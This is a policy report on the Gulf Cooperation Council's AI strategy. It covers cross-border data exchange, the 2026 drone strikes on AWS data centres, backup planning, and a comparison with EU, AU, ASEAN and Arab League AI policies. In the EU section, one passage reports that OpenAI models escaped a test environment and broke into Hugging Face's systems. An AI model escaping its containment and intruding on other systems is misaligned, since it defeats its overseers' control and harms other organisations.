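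Saudi Arabia also has an institution, the International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh. The Cabinet approved its statute in August 2026, and UNESCO sponsors it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). The statute gives the centre legal personality and financial and administrative independence, the Saudi news site Akhbaar 24 reported. This could allow it to publish research that embarrasses a ministry, though SDAIA's president says the authority works closely with it. The centre's job is research and public awareness, so a resident with a complaint about an AI system would still need a regulator or a court.

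These answers are mostly about how officials intend to use AI, whereas the critics want someone else to be able to check how they actually use it. A government could meet much of the criticism by publishing the error rates of its AI agents and letting an independent body investigate complaints. Soft regulation allows both, and the GCC strategy could recommend them without binding anyone. Bahrain's draft AI law would give residents stronger protection if parliament passed it, because it includes a right to compensation for damage.

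## Shared services, data and the security of data centres

Checking records across borders and hosting backups abroad are better subjects for a common strategy than chips or investment, over which the Gulf states compete. No government can do either alone, however much it spends on AI. It needs a neighbour's agreement to check that neighbour's records, and it needs someone else to host a backup outside its own territory.

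Both depend on interoperability, the ability of separate government systems to exchange data and use it correctly. Using it correctly is usually harder. One ministry's "date of licence" might be the day it first issued the licence, while another's is the day of the last renewal. A clerk comparing the two records might notice the difference, but software could treat the two dates as the same in thousands of cases.

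Data residency rules limit where data may go. A government might require hospital records or the population register to stay on servers inside the country, so that foreign courts and police cannot reach them. A data embassy lets a state keep such data in another country, under an agreement that the owner's law still applies and that the host's authorities will not demand access. Estonia signed such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017.

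### Existing joint services and cybersecurity

The six governments already have a joint e-government network, besides the service portal and the system for tracking suspicious web addresses that the ministers launched in the 2010s. In May 2025, the agency heads discussed the network's performance. They also told the joint services team to update member states regularly on use of the shared systems, according to The Daily Tribune. Usage figures therefore probably exist, but the notices of the meetings do not include any, so it is impossible to tell how much of the states' business the network carries.

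Akhbar Al Khaleej reported that the chair of the October 2026 meeting hoped connected services would establish what he called digital citizenship. Such services need a reliable way to prove who someone is. The digital trust group works on the certificates for this, though it is unclear how many services in one state accept a certificate from another.

The GCC set up a separate ministerial committee for cybersecurity in 2021 on a Saudi proposal, according to the National Cybersecurity Authority's *GCC Cybersecurity Executive Committee Holds Its Fifth Meeting* (2026). The ministerial committee has a Gulf cybersecurity strategy with an execution plan for 2024 to 2028. Its main practical project is a platform, developed with the Saudi Information Technology Company, on which the states share information about threats. If hackers attack a ministry in Muscat, for example, the platform could help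 Kuwait block the same attackers.

Arab Times' *Kuwait hosts GCC cybersecurity meeting to boost regional integration and digital security* (2025) reports that the cybersecurity authorities also discussed how to keep vital services running when they met in Kuwait in September 2025. Six months later, drones hit data centres in two member states. The committee's senior officials met online in July 2026. The Saudi notice of that meeting covers the threat platform, the execution plan and a podcast, but does not mention physical attacks. The platform is for sharing information about hackers, so it could do little to prevent such attacks.

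### An Omani physiotherapist applies for a licence in Bahrain

Suppose an Omani physiotherapist moves to Manama and applies online for a licence to practise there. The Bahraini licensing office needs her degree, her Omani licence and any disciplinary record, all of which are in Oman.

She first signs in with her Omani digital identity. The Bahraini system has to check that Oman issued the certificate and has not cancelled it. This check is ordinary cryptography, so a common AI rule would add little. The rule would matter if the system also compared her face with the photograph on her identity card, because face recognition sometimes rejects the right person. It could then require the office to offer her another way to prove her identity.

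The Bahraini office next asks Oman for the three records. It should receive only those, not her whole employment or medical history, and both sides should log the request. AI may already be used at this step, since software often has to match people across registers that spell names differently. If one register has "Al Balushi" and the other "Al Blushi", the software could miss her record or attach another woman's disciplinary case to her application. A common rule could set a minimum confidence for a match and require an official to check anything below it. It could also settle whether Bahrain may keep the Omani records to train its software, which she would probably not expect when she applied for a licence.

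The software then compares her training with Bahrain's requirements. If Bahrain requires 1,000 hours of supervised practice and the record from Oman shows 900 because her university listed her final placement separately, the software will recommend refusal. An official who sees only the recommendation would probably accept it, while one who also sees the figure of 900 and the document it came from could find the missing placement in a few minutes. The most useful common rule at this stage would therefore require software to show which record led to an unfavourable recommendation.

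The appeal is the hardest part because a Bahraini office made the decision, but the misleading record is held by a university in Oman. The applicant could spend months going back and forth between the office, which cannot correct the record, and the university, which cannot grant the licence. The two countries' data protection laws may give her some rights, but neither law can oblige the other country's offices to cooperate. A common rule could make the office that decided the case responsible for the complaint, including getting the record corrected abroad, and could set a deadline for the reply.

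Much of what she needs has little to do with AI. If a clerk had refused her without using AI, she would still need compatible records and an office willing to take her complaint. A strategy that covered only AI models would miss some of the most common causes of wrong decisions.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS said that drones had directly struck two of them, in the UAE, and that another had landed near the third, in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires did further damage. The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, described it as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of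 this size.

Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign against it. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the United States military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

Customers noticed quickly. *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) lists banks, payment companies and a taxi service that reported problems. *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (Khan, 2026) gives more detail on the banks.

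| Service | What failed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Careem (taxis and deliveries) | Disruption to the platform | Full service after 48 hours |
| Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) | Mobile banking and the contact centre | Mobile banking back after 48 hours |
| Emirates NBD (bank) | Delays in phone and WhatsApp banking | No date reported |
| Alaan and Hubpay (payments) | Disruption to services | No date reported |
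| AWS in the UAE | Two of three zones offline | Data in one zone lost, repairs continuing |
| AWS in Bahrain | One site damaged in March, whole region offline in April | Data held only there lost |

The strikes probably caused the banks' problems, but this is not certain. ADCB did not give a cause, and Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the fire at the AWS site was responsible. ADCB's branches, cash machines and web-based banking kept working throughout, so its customers could still reach their money.

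Bahrain came under attack again at the start of April. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian strike but did not name the company. The strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications company, which manages AWS systems there, according to a Financial Times report cited in Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). The Revolutionary Guard had just threatened American technology companies in the region. This was probably the strike that took a second part of the AWS Bahrain region out of service and left the whole region offline.

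On 30 April, AWS said that restoring normal operations would take several months. It told customers to move whatever they could still reach to other regions and to restore the rest from remote backups (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), a review of internet traffic by the American company Cloudflare, independently found that traffic to the AWS region in the UAE stayed low in the second quarter of the year.

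On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Most customers had already moved by then, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The published statements do not identify the customers that lost data, so it is unclear whether any government records were lost.

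The chair of the October meeting also spoke of Iranian attacks on internet lines, about which much less is public. In the spring, the six GCC states and Jordan asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, to condemn attacks on their networks. The Daily Tribune's *Gulf Countries, Jordan Demand Global Response to Iran Telecom Disruptions* names Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, the UAE and Jordan as the countries affected. The title of their submission to the ITU, *Impact on civilian telecommunications/ICT infrastructure* (2026), leaves out Qatar.

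The chair may have meant networks on land, such as Batelco's, because concerns about undersea cables seem to have been more about possible damage than actual damage. In May, an industry expert told The National (2026) that these concerns were valid but might take some time to come true.

Some Gulf states are more exposed to cable cuts than others. According to TeleGeography's *Navigating Hostile Waters*, most of the UAE's cables land at Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz, and most of Saudi Arabia's international capacity arrives through the Red Sea. If cables inside the Gulf failed, land routes could carry some of the traffic, but perhaps not all of it. The German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters* points out that ships took six months to repair three Red Sea cables cut in 2024, and that mines and debris could delay repairs in the Gulf even after the war.

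### The case for shared backup capacity

AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other. The zones are separate, so that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. This works well against ordinary accidents, but in Bahrain the damage spread across several zones and was more than the design could withstand. Bahrain's main island is only about 50 kilometres long, so buildings on it could not have been placed far apart.

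A small state therefore needs a copy of its important data abroad. Companies can rent data-centre space in Europe or Asia, as many AWS customers in effect did when they moved. A ministry may not have that choice if residency rules keep its data at home. Data embassies in other GCC states would let it keep a copy abroad under its own law.

AI makes this more expensive. A copy of a database is enough to save the records, but a government that relies on AI agents also needs somewhere to run them, with costly chips that would sit idle most of the time. Those chips are hard to get quickly. Justin Copie, whose company works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce capacity for running AI models is.

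Sharing spare servers could reduce the cost. Suppose each of the six governments needs 100 servers to keep its essential services going in an emergency. If each buys its own, they need 600 spare servers in total. If no more than two states ever have an emergency at once, a shared pool of 200 is enough, at a third of the cost.

The attacks cast doubt on that assumption. Drones damaged data centres in two member states on the same day, and the complaint to the ITU concerned networks in as many as four. Four states would need 400 servers, so a pool of 200 would give each of them half of what it needed. The pool could also be attacked. If Bahrain had kept its only backup in the damaged part of the UAE, it might have lost both copies.

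A backup site in western Saudi Arabia would be much further from Iran and close to the Red Sea cables, although those have also failed at times. A copy outside the Middle East would be safer still from a regional war. The most sensible arrangement is probably one copy in another Gulf state, which could take over quickly, and another much further away. The case for a backup abroad is much stronger than the case for one that only GCC states host.

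#### Linked systems can spread failures

Connecting governments' systems can also make all of them less reliable. If a service needs databases in all six states, and each works 99% of the time independently of the others, all six will be available together about 94% of the time (0.99⁶). The service would be down for about 21 days a year, compared with fewer than four for a service that needs one database.

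Shared trust systems carry a similar risk, even without an attack. On 5 May 2026, the registry for Germany's .de web addresses began producing invalid signatures during a routine replacement of its cryptographic keys. Systems around the world that checked those signatures rejected .de websites that were otherwise working normally, as Ohlsen describes. A mistake in a common Gulf certificate service could lock people out of government websites in six countries.

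This is a good reason to be careful about live links, but it counts much less against backups. A backup can stay offline most of the time, and an older offline copy can even protect a ministry if hackers corrupt the newer ones. Live services can have safeguards too. In the physiotherapist's case, the Bahraini office could accept certified paper records whenever the link to Oman failed.

#### States are reluctant to keep sensitive data abroad

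The political objection is harder to answer. In June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar and closed their borders with it, in a dispute that lasted until January 2021. After that, a Qatari official might well refuse to keep the country's population register in Riyadh, whatever safeguards the agreement included. Even friendly governments may worry that a neighbour's intelligence service could gain access to their data.

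Qatar could encrypt the stored copy and keep the keys in Doha, so that the host could not read it. The host could still switch off the power or refuse to give the copy back, which is another reason to have more than one copy. Encryption also helps less when a standby site has to run an AI system, because software normally has to decrypt data before working on it.

A data embassy offers only legal protection, so an agreement between Bahrain and its host would not have stopped a drone attack. Inverarity also argues that data centres lack adequate protection under international law.

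The states could start with data and software that would do little harm in the wrong hands, such as company registers, published laws and the programs that run public services. Losing these would still be very disruptive, and the states could agree on where to keep them much more easily than they could for medical or police files.

### What the strategy may cover

No report describes provisions in the GCC AI strategy on shared backup, data embassies or the protection of data centres. The strategy is more likely to cover interoperability, because it belongs to the e-government programme and the chair spoke at length about connected services, but this is also an inference.

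A chapter on the attacks is less likely because the agency heads gave Bahrain the mandate nine months before the first strikes. Bahrain still had seven months afterwards to add something, and its leaders clearly cared about the problem. The day before the ministers met, its interior minister called protecting data centres a decisive part of security, Akhbar Al Khaleej reported. But he oversees policing as well as digital government, and the GCC's cybersecurity committee already has its own strategy, so Bahrain may have preferred to raise the matter elsewhere.

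Even a strategy limited to public services could address part of the problem by advising ministries to find out, before they sign a contract for an AI system, where the system and its data will be hosted and which copy, if any, would survive if that site were destroyed. A system that existed only in the AWS Bahrain region would have had no surviving copy.

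## What other regional AI policies have achieved

Advice on where to host an AI system helps only if ministries follow it. The European Union (EU), the African Union (AU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Arab League have adopted common texts on AI since 2024, but their member governments have followed them unevenly.

| Text | Adopted by | Date | Legal force | Staff and money |
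|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council of the EU | 2024, amended 2026 | Binding law | AI Office in Brussels, national authorities |
| AU Continental AI Strategy | AU Executive Council | July 2024 | Non-binding | AU Commission, which has to look for funding |
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | Digital ministers | February 2024 | Voluntary | No dedicated fund known |
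| Arab AI strategy | Communications ministers | January 2025 | Apparently non-binding | Arab League committees, no budget known |

Governments around the world have been writing AI policies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so many of them would have acted without a regional text. A national strategy that merely came after a regional text is therefore weak evidence that the text caused it, but a national law that exists only to carry out the regional text is good evidence.

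### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk systems, including some that control access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The welfare software from the earlier example would probably count as high-risk if a ministry in the EU used it.

The Act applies directly in all 27 member states, but each state had to appoint two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks systems that are on sale, and a notifying authority approves the organisations that test systems before they go on sale. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

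*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most states were already behind a week before the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, nine states had appointed both authorities by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another twelve had appointed one or had announced plans, and six had appointed neither.

The institute's list nevertheless contains the clearest evidence that a regional AI text has caused national action. Denmark's law supplementing the Act took effect on the day of the deadline. Italy, Slovenia and Finland followed with their own, and the lower house of Poland's parliament passed one in June 2026. Without the Act, these parliaments would have had no reason to appoint authorities under it. Spain is a less clear case because it set up its AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the EU adopted the final text.

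States also had to identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities, and all 27 have done so. The deadline was nine months earlier, which gave them more time to catch up, but they probably all complied mainly because the task was easier. A government could list existing bodies, whereas a market surveillance authority needs staff who can investigate and fine companies. Both duties were binding, so legal force alone does not explain the difference.

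The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that fails to appoint a market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Even so, most states had not finished doing so by June 2026. The same page lists states' contact points, so anyone can see which states are late, but the list has not always been current. In March 2026 it had eight entries for 27 states, Marcelin reported. A version from that spring had no entry for Denmark, whose law had been in force for months.

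#### The revised timetable

The EU has postponed the most demanding rules in its AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says that Parliament approved a set of amendments in June 2026. The Council, where national governments vote, gave final approval the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the current dates for the rules. It also says the amendments were adopted on 29 May, which is probably a mistake, since both approvals came later.

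| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, national authorities, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, and transparency rules for some older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Each state must have a supervised environment for testing AI |
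| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and public services |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The last two dates were originally in August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are sixteen and twelve months. One reason was a lack of technical standards that companies could rely on to show that they comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly delayed the Act's requirements and left them as demanding as before.

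The Commission began its own enforcement on schedule in August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates advanced models had only 36 staff and can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. By November, the Commission had asked the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

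In one of those incidents, in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It was unclear how far the Commission could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The GCC would need a treaty or common legislation to copy this whole system, but not to copy the European AI Board. The Board has one representative from each member state and mainly advises and coordinates, much like the GCC's working group on AI. In November 2026, the Board's members compared their experience of market surveillance, test environments and training people to use AI, and the Commission published a summary. The GCC's working group could do the same under a guiding strategy.

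### The African Union's strategy

The AU's strategy is much closer in kind to the GCC's. The AU Executive Council, normally made up of foreign ministers, adopted it in Accra in July 2024. The Council is a higher body than any known to have backed the GCC strategy.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sets out fifteen areas of action, including public services, agriculture, data centres, skills and technical standards. It calls on member states to write national AI strategies, train specialists and raise money at home. It also gives the AU Commission, the union's permanent staff, the job of drawing up a five-year implementation plan, finding new sources of finance and holding an annual conference on AI safety. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a phased programme running from 2025 to 2030.

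National strategies are the easiest result to count. A table in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 of the AU's 55 members as having one by April 2026. It gives two dates for Zimbabwe, 2023 and 2026, and lists Lesotho both as having a strategy and as still developing one. The ranges below allow for this.

| Period | Countries that adopted a first AI strategy | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
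| 2018–2021 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2022–2023 | 5 or 6 | 2.5 to 3 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 |
| January 2025 – April 2026 | 4 to 6 | 3 to 4.5 |

The AU's call does not appear to have made a large difference, since the pace of adoption did not clearly rise after July 2024. It had already risen in 2022 and 2023, and it has gone up only a little since then, if at all. At least seven of the countries adopted their strategies before the AU had one.

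The dates are also uncertain. The OECD dates the Nigerian and Libyan strategies to 2025, whereas African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025) dates them to 2024, perhaps because it counts drafts. If officials published drafts in 2024, they probably started work before the AU adopted its strategy. National work could also have influenced the AU strategy, since the AU drew on experts from its member states to write it.

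The AU may still have influenced the later strategies. A national plan that cited the AU's text and adopted one of its less obvious proposals would be good evidence, but the OECD's study does not trace any national plan back to the AU.

Fewer governments have done much to carry out their strategies. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* summarises a review of twenty countries, which found that few had backed their plans with laws, budgets or ways to hold officials accountable. The African Union has the same problem in other fields. The Institute for Security Studies' *AU summit 2026* (2026) counts 59 commitments from that year's summit and describes persistent gaps in carrying out such commitments.

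A lack of money partly explains the African record. Governments told the OECD that they lacked computing power, skilled staff and stable funding to keep systems running after a pilot. These shortages are much less of a problem in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi. But the OECD also found that responsibility for AI was spread over several ministries that were only beginning to coordinate, and Kuwait and Qatar have a milder form of that problem.

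### ASEAN's guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed their guide in Singapore in February 2024 and added a second on generative AI a year later. Like the GCC AI strategy, the guide came from ministers responsible for digital policy and does not bind any state. It is mainly for organisations that develop or use AI, so a government could support it fully without passing a law.

The guide has seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centricity. It explains how to apply them, covering whom to make responsible inside an organisation, how much human control a decision needs, how to manage data and models, and what to tell users. It also includes a risk assessment template and examples from companies and public bodies. This guidance is much more practical than anything in iGA's summary of the GCC AI ethics guide.

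Much of the ASEAN guide follows a framework that Singapore published in 2019. Good practice in Singapore is therefore poor evidence that the guide works. The same problem applies to Bahrain and the texts it drafted for the GCC. Malaysia published national guidelines with seven principles in September 2024. The ASEAN guide may have influenced them, but UNESCO's Recommendation, which all the ASEAN states had already accepted, contains similar principles.

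Vietnam went further and passed a binding AI law in December 2025. The law sorts systems by risk, so it resembles the EU's AI Act more than ASEAN's voluntary guide. The guide did not prevent this, and the GCC AI strategy would similarly leave Bahrain free to pass its own draft AI law. Vietnam's choice also suggests that a government that wants legal rules may learn more from a detailed foreign law than from its own region's guidance.

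### The Arab League's strategy and the Gulf states

All six GCC states belong to the Arab League, so each now has two regional AI strategies. Bahrain's Transport Ministry had warned that the second could duplicate the first.

An earlier draft gives some idea of what the Arab strategy covers. ESCWA's *Proposal for a unified Arab strategic vision for artificial intelligence* (2021), from the UN's commission for Western Asia, lists these areas for cooperation:

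- Arabic language processing
- medicine and health care
- education and scientific research
- climate and environmental studies
- disaster management
- digital government services
- cybersecurity

The last two overlap with the work of the GCC's committees, and the draft also covers every subject in Oman's 2025 proposals to them. If the GCC AI strategy includes the same subjects, the ministry's warning was reasonable.

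There is little evidence of what Arab governments have done as a result of their strategy. Their AI committee met in Tunisia on 27 July 2026. The Arab Federation for Digital Economy, which took part, describes a talk on AI agents and the need for human oversight and safe testing, but does not mention any report on how states were carrying out the strategy.

A second committee met the next day and discussed a more concrete initiative, a portal where Arab states can look for international partners for digital projects. Arab ministers had approved the initiative in January 2026. To take part, a state has to sign a framework agreement and name the officials who will enter and approve its projects. A committee chaired by the Arab League then reviews the projects, and the Federation runs the portal. The portal was ready by July but could not open until the states named their representatives.

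The portal's design would suit an AI policy, although the portal itself is not one. A state that signs up has to name someone to do the work, and other governments can easily see whether it has signed up. The same committee also wanted fixed dates for collecting data on the digital economy, probably because some states had been sending theirs late.

In September 2026, Arab officials discussed how to fit such policies together at a two-day forum in Doha involving the UN Development Programme and the Doha Institute for Graduate Studies. *Doha forum charts course for Arab AI, digital policy* (Lamari, 2026) reports that Lebanon's minister for administrative reform, Fadi Makki, argued that national strategies should complement each other and that common standards for cybersecurity, interoperability and data exchange should come first. Libya's minister asked for more use of the GCC's experience.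 Qatar's communications minister attended, and eight weeks later he represented his country at the GCC ministers' meeting in Manama.

The two strategies are unlikely to conflict legally, since neither seems to be binding, but they could still be a nuisance in practice. If both organisations asked Oman how many of its public services use AI, and only one counted chatbots, Omani officials would have to count twice, and the two totals would not be comparable.

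Different standards for exchanging data would be a more serious problem. Many people who work in the Gulf come from Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon, so a licensing office in Bahrain probably needs Egyptian degree records more often than Omani ones. If the GCC chose a format that other Arab states did not use, the office would need two systems. The six states would do better to adopt an Arab standard where one exists and write their own only where none does.

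Language is another subject that suits the wider group, because Arabic text from 22 countries is more useful for training a model than text from six. The Gulf states would still have to supply recordings of their own dialects.

### What seems to make governments follow through

Four texts are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. The EU has enforceable duties, deadlines, permanent staff, public lists and courts, so its results could come from any of these or from the combination.

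Enforceable duties probably matter most, because only the EU's AI Act has clearly led to national laws. Governments still acted late, however, and they completed the cheap duty much more fully than the expensive one. Cost to each government also mattered under the GCC's VAT agreement, even though it too was binding.

Deadlines are useful if the necessary preparation is complete. Denmark met the EU's deadline, but companies could hardly rely on unfinished standards, and the EU had to move the dates. A Gulf deadline for safe AI purchasing, for example, should come after the states have agreed on model contract terms.

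The AU, ASEAN and the Arab League all have permanent secretariats, but there is still little evidence that their AI texts changed national policy. A secretariat does not seem to be enough. Its staff also need a specific task, such as running the Arab portal or checking which authorities a state has appointed.

Funding matters most for poorer states and for work that continues after a pilot. Public reporting helps outsiders distinguish a successful strategy from one that governments have ignored. For example, it showed that nine EU states had appointed both authorities.

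| Feature | GCC AI strategy |
|---|---|
| Enforceable duties | Lacks them, since it is a guiding strategy |
| Secretariat | The GCC has a General Secretariat that follows up decisions, but its role in this strategy is undisclosed |
| Deadlines | Not disclosed |
| Public reporting | Not disclosed |
| Funding | Not disclosed |

Neither Akhbar Al Khaleej nor Gulf Times mentions a deadline, a budget or a reporting duty, but the strategy could still contain all three.

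Public reporting would be the easiest of these features to add later, because it needs no treaty. The General Secretariat has only six states to cover, so it could publish one page a year showing which had adopted the strategy, who was responsible for it in each, and what each state had changed.
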